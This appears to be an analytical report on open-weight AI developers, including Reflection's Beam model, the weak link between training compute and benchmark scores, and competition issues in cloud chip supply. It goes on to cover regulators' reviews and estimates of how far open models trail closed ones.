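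An open model doesn't need as much compute as the largest closed ones. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once ran fast enough to supply, in theory, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is about twice the estimate for pretraining a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 17 trillion tokens. But Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation and AI training use chips differently, so the two speeds are not directly comparable. Memory is also an obstacle, because under Covenant's method every worker would have to hold all 2.8 trillion of the model's parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 5.6 terabytes, several times what an eight-GPU server can hold.

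Large companies can also use any method that makes slow connections more useful. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the companies with the most chips to keep their lead. They also warn that a developer could split a training run among several cloud providers to stay below a regulatory limit. The November 2026 export rule partly addresses this by counting linked data centres together, but officials would first have to discover that the centres are linked.

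Scattered machines may be better suited to generating attempts for reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect tested this by using more than 800 machines to help post-train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though decentralised training might not have been the cause. Prime Intellect then trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

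### Starting from someone else's weights

INTELLECT-2 avoided the cost of pretraining by starting from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained and published. The cheapest way to get a capable model is to download published weights and continue training on examples of the work the model should do.

Turning a pretrained model into a chat model can cost a tiny fraction of what pretraining does. Lidin and colleagues did this for Covenant-72B with 14.8 billion tokens of examples, a little over 1 per cent as many as it was pretrained on. Training Trinity Large on that many tokens would take about 1,400 GPU-hours at Arcee's speed. That would cost about $15,000 at the higher rental price, compared with $17.6 million for pretraining.

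Heavier post-training, such as Beam's reinforcement learning, costs far more, but a developer that starts from published weights can choose how much of it to do.

The saving exists only because another developer paid for pretraining. Hugging Face hosts almost 2 million models, but 1 per cent of them account for 99 per cent of downloads, according to research that Linåker and colleagues cite. Many of the rest are adaptations of a popular model for another language, task or type of hardware.

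The developer also inherits the original model's limits. Extra training can teach a model a company's procedures cheaply, but it is a poor way to add broad knowledge that the pretraining text lacked. Some licences, including Moonshot's for Kimi K3, also apply to adapted versions. Customers who distrust a Chinese model may not trust an American company's adaptation of it, which is one reason Arcee gave up this business model.

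Arcee's move to pretraining also shows what happens when developers stop releasing suitable new weights. A company can keep adapting models it has already downloaded, but they become outdated. It then has to find another base model, perhaps from a group that shares the cost of training, such as Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, or pay to pretrain its own.

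## How far does compute explain which developers lead?

Access to chips could decide who builds the best open models in two ways. Developers may need some minimum of compute to compete at all (the threshold claim), and among developers past that minimum, those with more compute may build better models (the scaling claim). A case like Poolside's lost cluster is relevant only to the threshold claim. Testing the scaling claim requires comparing developers that did get their chips, by how much compute they had and their models' scores.

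### Compute and scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, combines the results into an Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests. It gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and a general category that covers knowledge and reasoning.

Scores from different versions are not comparable. Beam scored 30 on an earlier version, 16 points behind the leading open model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to FutureSearch. Version 5 then removed four tests, added three and kept only the hard part of a physics test. Beam's score dropped to 17.7 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro's to 30. The top open-weight score is still about 46, but it now belongs to a different model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

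Compute is harder to compare, because few developers disclose how much text they trained on. DeepSeek V3, for example, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports 28.5 trillion for Z.ai's GLM-5. The table's compute estimates are therefore based on an assumed 15 to 30 trillion tokens for most models and the usual six operations per active parameter per token. Beam's estimate is based on its disclosed token total, and GLM-5.3's on the assumption that its pretraining was the same as GLM-5's. The scores and active parameter counts come from Artificial Analysis.

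| Model | Release | Active parameters | Pretraining compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Index score, v5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 104 billion | 9.4–18.7 (estimate) | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September 2026, updated October | 16 billion | 1.4–2.9 (estimate) | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | 40 billion | 6.8 (estimate) | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Late 2026 | 17 billion | 1.5–3.1 (estimate) | 31 |
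| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | By October 2026 | 42 billion | 3.8–7.6 (estimate) | 30 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | October 2026 | 25 billion | 2.3–4.5 (estimate) | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Unconfirmed | 52 billion | 4.7–9.4 (estimate) | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | 27 billion | 2.4–4.9 (estimate) | 20 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | September 2026 | 23 billion | 2.1–4.1 (estimate) | 18 |
| Beam | October 2026 | 23 billion | 3.3 (from disclosed figures) | 18 |
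| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Unconfirmed | 12 billion | 1.1–2.2 (estimate) | 14 |

Amazon's Ergo and Meta's Muse Spark Open are missing for lack of a score on the same version.

The model with the most active parameters scores highest and the one with the fewest scores lowest, as the scaling claim predicts. In between, scores follow parameter count much less closely. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash beats Mistral Large 4 by seven points with less than a third of the active parameters. Across all eleven models, the rank correlation between active parameters and score is about 0.37, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. Without Kimi K3.1 Pro, it is about 0.15. With so few models, neither figure is distinguishable from chance.

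Models from a single company can also break the pattern. On Artificial Analysis' second measure, the Progress Index, which uses a different scale, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores 320 with 6 billion active parameters, while a Qwen3.8 model with 95 billion scores 318, according to *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. Alibaba may have used its larger models to help train the small one, in which case counting only the small model's own training run would understate the compute behind it.

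Total parameters can make such contrasts look bigger than they are. In August, Willison (2026) called Qwen3.8 27B "a truly astonishing model" because it scored one point below GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. But Qwen3.8 27B uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token. If GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion per token, as its successor does, the Qwen model needs about two-thirds as much compute per token.

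The table's biggest weakness is that it covers only pretraining. Including reinforcement learning, failed runs and experiments could change the order, but most of these developers, unlike Reflection, publish little about them.

### Beam's fifteen weeks

Axios reported on 22 June 2026 that Reflection's contract with SpaceX gave it immediate access to chips at Colossus 2. Reflection unveiled Beam 15 weeks later, on 5 October, and released the weights on 16 October. In August, FutureSearch had forecast a median release date of 25 January 2027, partly because it thought nobody could fit a frontier pretraining run and post-training into a quarter. Reflection came close to doing so, unless it began training on other chips before June.

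The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300s, or about 3.2 million GPU-hours. Pretraining and the four weeks of reinforcement learning together took about seven weeks, so the two months of training that Deutscher reported probably included both.

A developer's access to chips can be a poor guide to how much compute goes into its model. By the formula, Beam's pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the same as the estimate for DeepSeek V3, a model from December 2024, even though Reflection had three times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, and much faster ones. Reflection's chips averaged about 13 per cent of their peak BF16 speed over the whole run. The technical report gives 21 per cent for steady running, and at that rate the run would have taken about 13 days.

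Reinforcement learning may have taken more than twice as many GPU-hours as pretraining. At least four-fifths of the chips used for reinforcement learning generated attempts at tasks, and the rest updated the model's weights.

Reflection described Beam as competitive with GLM-5.2 on coding and agent tasks but behind Kimi K3. Beam scored 80.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 88.3 for Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*). Kimi K3's weights had been out since July. Z.ai had also replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 by the time Beam appeared (Forlini).

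The index shows a wider gap. Beam is 28 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out a month later and has more than four times as many active parameters. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash fits the scaling claim less well, because it is 15 points ahead of Beam with about a third fewer active parameters. DeepSeek would have had to train it on about 35 trillion tokens to match Beam's pretraining compute.

### Why Beam trails

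Reflection chose to make Beam a mid-sized model. Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that Beam belongs with the fast "workhorse" models that developers use for everyday jobs. During reinforcement learning, the company penalised long answers so that Beam would use fewer tokens per task. This seems to have worked, as only two of the model versions in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* finish a task faster. Beam takes about 2.2 minutes on average, compared with 13 for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and 39 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

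Some of that speed comes from the hosts' hardware. But if each model generated tokens continuously at its measured speed, Beam would produce about 34,000 tokens per task and DeepSeek's model about 139,000. DeepSeek's model would then use nearly three times as much compute per task as Beam, even though it has fewer active parameters. Some of its 15-point lead may therefore come from longer reasoning on each task, which raises index scores, rather than from training. Reflection could probably narrow the gap by having Beam generate more tokens, but that would reduce the efficiency it advertises.

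Beam might also have improved with more time on the cluster. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, it solved 35 per cent of tasks on the first try when the reinforcement learning run was 79 per cent complete, and 41 per cent at the end. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says scores across its tests were still rising, with "no sign of a plateau". This is some of the best evidence for the scaling claim, because the developer and the underlying model stayed the same. However, Reflection introduced harder software tasks 83 per cent of the way through the run, so better training material may explain some of the gain.

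Experience is also a plausible explanation. FutureSearch observes that first models from new laboratories almost never lead the rankings. Reflection's staff had also nearly quadrupled in less than a year, so most of them were new. Reflection reports that Thinking Machines' first model, Inkling, scored 77.6 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software bugs, while Beam scored 80.9. Thinking Machines' next release, Inkling 2 Small, is 13 points ahead of Beam on the index with fewer active parameters. Thinking Machines may have had more compute by then, but the model's size is not evidence of that.

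Reflection's pretraining data is harder to blame. The company started with 245 billion web pages and built its own filters for technical subjects, because standard filters would have discarded 80 to 88 per cent of the mathematics, code and science text that its own kept. This left 13.7 trillion unique tokens, many of which it repeated to reach 23.8 trillion. In Reflection's tests, Beam's base model mostly beat the base models of larger rivals. It scored 87.3 on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, compared with 76.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model.

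Those results may not be a fair comparison, because Reflection chose the tests and its base model had apparently already been through "midtraining", an intermediate stage with many coding and terminal exercises. If the comparison is roughly fair, Beam lost ground after pretraining, where Reflection spent most of its GPU-hours. The quality of the training tasks probably matters a great deal at that stage. Reflection collected several million tasks, some of them bought from vendors, and kept fewer than a million after removing those that were broken, too easy, too hard or possible to cheat on. A developer that has been refining its tasks for longer could get more from each GPU-hour.

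Beam may also have relied less on other companies' models. Reflection says it trained Beam without distillation, according to Huxiu's *Reflection AI发布开放权重模型Beam，主攻编程与推理任务* (2026). The technical report describes a "distillation" step, but that step merges two specialised versions of Beam. If Kratsios is right that Moonshot distilled Claude, the table understates the compute behind Moonshot's model. Distillation can't explain the whole Chinese lead, though, since comparable public evidence doesn't exist for every model above Beam.

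### Separating compute from methods

Reflection had to separate the effects of compute and methods in its own research, because a change to the training recipe is worth keeping only if it does more than a larger run would. The company trained a series of models with its existing recipe and fitted a curve that predicts the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from the compute. It could then score each proposed change:

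compute efficiency = compute the old recipe would need for the same loss ÷ compute the new recipe used

If a new recipe needs 10²² FLOP to reach a loss that would have taken the old one 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, its compute efficiency is 1.2. Reflection treated differences of 5 per cent or less as noise. It tested changes on models with roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and found that models below 500 million gave little useful information.

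These tests take a lot of compute. A 6-billion-parameter test that uses as many tokens per parameter as the final run needs about 7 per cent as much compute, or some 210,000 GPU-hours, so fifteen of them would use about as much as pretraining Beam. Finding better methods therefore depends partly on compute, and a developer with few chips has to find them with fewer experiments or borrow them from published work, as Arcee did.

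Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of compute and better methods across the whole industry in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a study with Epoch AI. They fitted a scaling law in which methods improve over time to more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute still contributed more to overall progress than better methods did.

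At that rate, a developer whose methods are three months out of date needs only about 30 per cent more compute to keep up. Over the 22 months between DeepSeek V3 and Beam, better methods would have had the same effect as an almost sevenfold increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, question whether methods improve so evenly. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured the loss in efficiency. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others contributed a further gain of less than tenfold. The earlier study implied a gain of about 22,000-fold over the same period. Most of the difference came from innovations whose benefit grows with scale, mainly the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer. If this is right, a developer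 with few chips gains less from new methods than the average suggests, and may be unable to tell which ones will matter in a large model.

The most direct test is *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), in which Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson compared 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. They used regressions to estimate how much of a model's performance comes from its training compute, its release date and its developer. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance. Below the frontier, methods mattered much more, and a single company could produce two models whose compute efficiency differed more than 40-fold.

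This is compatible with the weak pattern among open models. Compute explains most of the variation when some models use thousands of times as much as others, but the models in the table probably differ by less than twentyfold in pretraining compute. Over that range, a 40-fold difference in efficiency could easily put a model trained with less compute ahead of one trained with more.

### What would overturn this conclusion

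The evidence supports the threshold claim. Nearly all the models in the table probably took at least 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. Covenant-72B, which used about half that, only matched a model from 2023. At the average speed of Beam's pretraining, 10²⁴ FLOP takes nearly a million GPU-hours, or about 2,000 GB300s running for three weeks. Post-training and experiments raise the requirement considerably, but the total is still far below what Reflection rents.

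The threshold claim would be wrong if a model ranked near the top after using much less compute and without learning from a larger model. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next may already come close to being such a model. It has 6 billion active parameters, so if Alibaba trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the training would have needed only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Whether it counts as a counterexample depends on how much it learned from Alibaba's larger models, which is unknown.

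More compute improves a model when the developer and its methods stay the same, but it doesn't reliably predict which of several well-equipped developers will lead. This conclusion depends on estimates that could be badly wrong. If DeepSeek and Thinking Machines disclosed reinforcement learning runs several times the size of Beam's, their small models would no longer be counterexamples to the stronger claim that compute predicts which developer leads. Kimi K3.1 Pro already fits that claim, since it has the highest score and probably the most pretraining compute.

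Reflection's next model should help show whether limited compute held Beam back. The company is training a larger model, reportedly for release in early 2027, with much the same team and suppliers. If it overtakes contemporary Chinese models, Beam was probably held back by its size and its short time on the cluster. If Reflection uses several times as much compute and still trails smaller Chinese models, a lack of chips was not the company's main problem. In its latest forecast, FutureSearch gives Reflection an 8 per cent chance of holding first place among open-weight models at any point before 2028.

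## What do these deals do to competition?

A developer needs a minimum amount of compute to compete, so the companies that supply chips, or pay for them, influence how many developers there are. SpaceX's chips and Nvidia's money helped Reflection become a competitor. But if newcomers depend on a few suppliers, those suppliers can choose which newcomers enter and what the newcomers have to give up in return.

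### New competitors and lower prices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, used its legal powers to obtain internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its staff study, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers three partnerships between these companies up to September 2024. At least one of the companies believed that only a few developers could improve on the best models of the time, and that partnerships with cloud companies were an important way to get enough computing power. Without such deals, there might be even fewer frontier developers.

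Open models can also force closed developers to charge less. In the earlier example, a closed model costs $10 per million tokens, of which $4 pays for computing. If its developer sells 100 billion tokens a month, it makes $600,000 before other costs. Suppose an open model then appears at $5, and the closed developer could keep all its customers by cutting its price to $7. It would make $300,000. If it stayed at $10 and lost 40 per cent of its sales, it would still make $360,000. The price cut would be worthwhile only if the developer would otherwise lose more than half its sales. A cheap open model may therefore have little effect on closed prices until many customers consider it good enough for their work.

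If that happens, AI will become more like a commodity, which could reduce profit margins at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios points out. Restricting open models could instead make AI more expensive to use.

So far, most of this pressure has come from China. Kimi K3.1 Pro would compete with closed models even if Reflection had never rented chips. The American deals matter most to customers that won't use Chinese models, such as US government agencies, because without the deals they would have fewer open models to choose from.

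Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Better chips and methods probably explain much of this decline, so it doesn't measure competition alone. Open models can also become more expensive, as DeepSeek's did in August 2026.

### How concentrated is the supply?

A supplier has less power over a developer that can easily switch to another supplier. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) measured shares of the general cloud market. In 2024, Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the market for basic computing, storage and networking in the UK and the European Economic Area, and Google had 5 to 10 per cent.

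The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. Even the lowest figures in those ranges give:

30² + 30² + 5² = 1,825

Smaller companies would add a little more. US authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

However, the CMA found that renting AI chips is no substitute for ordinary cloud services, and that the customers are mainly a small number of AI developers. New suppliers have done better in this market. SpaceX became a major supplier within months, and customers other than hyperscalers accounted for a growing share of Nvidia's data centre sales, reaching 45 per cent in the quarter to July 2026. Hyperscalers probably have a larger share of all AI chips than of Nvidia's sales, because Amazon and Google also use chips they designed themselves.

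Some of the neoclouds' capacity goes to the largest companies anyway. Nebius, for example, has far larger contracts with Meta and Microsoft than with Reflection.

Having several cloud companies to choose from also doesn't help much if they all depend on the same chip maker. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a review of the effects on rights in the European Union, Marciniak (2026) warns that an apparent variety of models can hide this kind of dependence. Reflection's second supplier makes it somewhat less dependent on SpaceX but no less dependent on Nvidia, since both suppliers rent it Nvidia chips.

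### Reserving scarce capacity

A large customer that books chips years ahead can leave too few for newcomers, whether or not it means to. In a document the FTC obtained, a cloud company complained that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" at steep discounts, and that this encouraged hoarding. In 2023, one of the cloud companies wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips in short bursts but couldn't commit to long contracts.

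Google publicly offered discounts of around 56 per cent on some GPU services to customers that committed for three years. At that discount, a startup that can't plan that far ahead pays about 2.3 times as much for the same chip.

The CMA concluded that agreements in which customers commit to spend a certain amount don't harm competition, because rival cloud companies can profitably compete against them. That reasoning works if rivals have capacity to offer. In the spring of 2026, many suppliers of AI chips had none, so a newcomer couldn't have rented a large cluster from them at a normal price.

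Reservations also help suppliers finance new chips, so they do the most harm when customers leave the reserved chips idle. By late 2026, some AI startups had more servers than they needed. Subletting puts idle chips back on the market, so a contract that forbids it could hurt other developers as well as the customer.

### Favouring a developer the supplier partly owns

If a chip supplier owns 5 per cent of a developer and refuses to sell chips to that developer's rival, the supplier gains 5 cents for every dollar of profit that moves from the rival to the developer. When chips are plentiful, it also loses the profit on the sale, which is usually much larger than that gain. In a shortage, it can sell the same chips to someone else at the same price, so the refusal costs it almost nothing. Favouritism is therefore most likely during shortages, when developers have the fewest alternatives.

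The FTC staff wrote that a cloud company might limit other developers' access for this reason, but they reported no case of one doing so. No clear case has appeared in the public record since. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic, Google and Reflection, all of which compete with its Grok models. Nvidia has invested in so many developers that favouring one could reduce the value of its shares in another. But it reportedly wants to approve neoclouds' customers, which would give it the means to discriminate among them, so its use of that power would be worth watching.

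An investor may also decide not to compete with the developer it supports. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner. That investment strengthened one developer but may have prevented another from emerging.

### Investment that returns as cloud spending

Cloud companies often require a developer to spend much of their investment on their own services, which the FTC calls circular spending. The FTC study gives these publicly reported figures for the three partnerships:

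| Partnership | Amount invested | Developer's commitment to the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any linked to the latest $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

This arrangement gives a cloud company an advantage over ordinary investors. If it invests $4 billion, gets all of it back as cloud sales and spends $2.4 billion to provide the computing, it has in effect paid $2.4 billion for its shares. A pension fund would pay the full $4 billion for the same shares. The cloud company can therefore accept a higher valuation, which helps the developer raise money. But a smaller cloud company with little cash to invest could lose the developer as a customer even if its computing is cheaper.

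The investor's risk is also lower than it looks. One cloud company noted that if its partner defaulted, it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally.

Reflection's contract with SpaceX differs from the arrangements that the FTC studied, because SpaceX isn't known to have invested in Reflection. The cloud credits that Alibaba reportedly gave Moonshot are closer to those arrangements.

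### Exclusive terms

Some partnerships restrict where a developer can train its models or sell access to them. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019 and built a supercomputer that only OpenAI could use. In at least one partnership, the developer could not offer a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, or attract customers to its own service with substantially better models.

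Leaving a cloud provider can be slow even when the contract allows it. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. Some chips also tie a developer to one cloud. Amazon and Google rent out chips of their own design, and software written for those chips needs changes before it can run on Nvidia's.

These restrictions have weakened since the FTC collected its evidence. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new capacity and kept only a right of first refusal. Anthropic rents hundreds of thousands of GPUs from SpaceX, even though Amazon and Google have both invested in it. The largest developers now need more chips than any one supplier can easily provide, which makes exclusivity hard to maintain.

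A small developer could more easily manage with one supplier, so an exclusive contract might bind it for longer. Reflection has contracts with both SpaceX and Nebius, which suggests that neither has the exclusive right to supply it with computing power. Exclusive rights to sell a model would be worth much less if the developer published the weights, because any host that met the licence terms could then offer the model.

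### What a supplier can learn

The documents contain more detail about confidential information than about favouritism. According to the FTC, cloud companies saw partners' financial results, customer numbers and, in one case, weekly revenue trends. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Another document calls engineers who worked inside a partner company "the primary vehicle" for transferring knowledge between the two companies.

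All three cloud companies also develop models that may compete with their partners'. One company's documents mention the risk of a cloud company "cloning" its partner's research. However, the partners had agreed to share much of this information, and the FTC staff did not find that anyone had broken the law.

A supplier learns far less from an ordinary rental than from these partnerships. But if it learned early that a developer was running out of money, it could still demand a higher rent or offer to buy the company cheaply.

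### Deals that avoid merger review

In the United States, companies have to notify the authorities before most large acquisitions and then wait while officials decide whether to investigate. Buying a company's shares or assets counts as an acquisition, as does buying an exclusive licence to some kinds of technology. Buying a non-exclusive licence or hiring people generally doesn't. A buyer can therefore obtain a startup's technology and its most important staff without the usual review.

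The FTC study describes three examples from 2024 of a startup's leader going to work for a much larger competitor. Microsoft made the head of Inflection the chief executive of its AI division, Amazon hired the head of Adept to run one of its AI units, and Google brought back the founder of Character.ai to help lead work on Gemini.

Nvidia's agreement with the chip startup Groq is now the main antitrust test of such deals in the United States. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence and hired several executives, including Groq's founder. The Justice Department began investigating soon after the announcement in December 2025 and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Investigators want to know whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Reuters puts the price at $17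 billion, while some other reports put it at $20 billion. An Nvidia spokesperson called the deal a "prime example" of the American system promoting innovation and rewarding entrepreneurs.

The result could affect open-weight developers, because Nvidia's deal with Poolside has a similar structure and Constantin lists the same route among the options for Reflection. The Justice Department can still challenge a deal that the companies didn't have to report, but by then the staff may have moved and the startup may be too weak to recover.

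Regulators elsewhere have treated such a deal as a merger. The UK's CMA reviewed Microsoft's deal with Inflection in 2024 and cleared it because Inflection was not a strong competitor. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but dropped the case after EU member states withdrew their requests for a review. They did so because a court ruling had limited when the Commission could accept such requests.

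Minority investments can be harder to review. In March 2025, the CMA decided it could not examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger because Microsoft had not gained control of the company.

### What the authorities have done since

The FTC's commissioners disagreed about its study. Andrew Ferguson supported publication but objected to the section on possible effects on competition, which he called speculation based on a quick, narrow study. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), issued days before he became the FTC's chairman, he told readers to skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". But he also wrote that the agency must make sure large technology companies don't control AI innovators in order to weaken them as competitors.

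His criticism of the evidence is fair, because the staff examined documents from five companies and none from the startups that might have lost access to chips. The study shows what the contracts allowed and what some executives wanted, but it can't show whether other developers were worse off as a result.

The British inquiry went further and found that competition in cloud services was not working well. The two largest suppliers had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and less than 1 per cent of customers switched supplier each year. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA investigate whether to give Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose rules on how they treat customers and rivals. The CMA's board decided not to prioritise those investigations, according to the law firm Macfarlanes.

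Instead, the board negotiated voluntary changes, set out in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft agreed to drop egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud, for UK customers that switch supplier. They also agreed to lower the fees for customers that use several clouds and to make their services work together more easily. Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, told The Stack, a technology news site, that this was "perfectly sensible and pragmatic". Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud company, warned that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce.

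In October 2026, the CMA said more could be done to improve customers' choice. It has since asked cloud developers for evidence about some of the tools they use (*Business software and cloud services*, 2026). It has also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for its business software, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027 (*Proposed decision*, 2026). That case could help AI developers that want their models to work inside Microsoft's office programs, but it won't increase their access to chips.

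The changes to egress fees probably won't help them much either. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is about 95 terabytes, which would cost around $9,000 to move at 9 cents a gigabyte, a common list price. Even if Reflection moved a hundred times as much data, the fee would be less than 1 per cent of one month's rent at SpaceX.

In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether to bring Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat customers and rivals. Like the CMA's inquiry, this investigation concerns the largest general cloud companies. No authority appears to have taken public action on Nvidia's terms for neoclouds, though those terms may have more influence over which startups get chips.

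### Possible remedies and their problems

A regulator could forbid suppliers from discriminating between developers. A company that rents out chips would then have to offer similar terms to similar customers, including those that compete with its own models or with companies it has invested in. The regulator could also require it to keep customers' confidential information from the staff who build its models.

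It is hard to decide which customers are similar. A supplier has good reasons to charge less for a three-year contract with Microsoft than for a six-month contract with a startup that may run out of money. If the rule allowed for every difference like this, it would be easy to evade. A stricter rule could discourage suppliers from giving discounts, or from building capacity they couldn't reserve for their own use. A narrower ban on favouring companies the supplier partly owns would avoid some of these problems, but officials would still need to see private contracts to enforce it.

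Governments could also require notification when a company licenses a startup's technology and hires a large part of its staff within a short period. This would close the gap in the American system without banning any deals. Startups and their investors would object that the rule makes it harder to sell a struggling company. A year-long review could put a company with Reflection's costs out of business, since Reflection would owe SpaceX $1.8 billion over that year if it kept all its chips. Investors may put less money into new developers if they expect more trouble getting it back, which would reduce the competition the rule is meant to protect. A short deadline for the review would reduce these risks.

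Public computing programmes would give some developers an alternative to private suppliers. Marciniak argues that competition policy needs public research capacity alongside it, partly so that researchers can examine AI systems without depending on the companies that sell them. A modest programme could serve that purpose. Supporting a commercial competitor would cost far more, and officials would have to choose which developers get to use the chips. A government that fills its data centres with Nvidia chips would also add to demand for them and leave developers just as dependent on Nvidia.

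## Do these releases spread frontier capability, and to whom?

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but running one takes far fewer. When a developer publishes a model's weights, people who could never have rented a training cluster can benefit from the model. How much they gain depends on how far it trails the best closed models and whether they can afford to run it.

### How far behind are open models?

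Until July 2026, American officials and AI companies took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 then beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of building website interfaces. Broader measures still show a gap, mostly of three to eight months.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. On average, that date was four months earlier. The gap in score averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

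The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as caught up if it outscores the closed model in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap grows to six months.

Mozilla gets 4.4 months from a different kind of data. The research group METR estimates the longest task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete half the time. In Mozilla's fit, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

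2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open one can manage about seven hours.

Mozilla also finds that the figure for open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but an earlier forecast of this kind has failed. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend in Artificial Analysis' main index and projected that the gap would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted this because the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

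Government testers have found larger gaps, partly because they use some tests that developers haven't seen. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own published results suggested about two months.

CAISI's method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. On the resulting scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

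Two months later, the gap looked smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

The UK's AI Security Institute measured how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier in cyberattack skills and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to 10 months for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Epoch AI later estimated a gap of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

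| Source | Open model | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January–May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Mozilla | Trend to September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Dborin | Trend to June 2026 | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capability, some private tests | 8 months |
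| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General capability, some private tests | 6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | General capability | 93 days |
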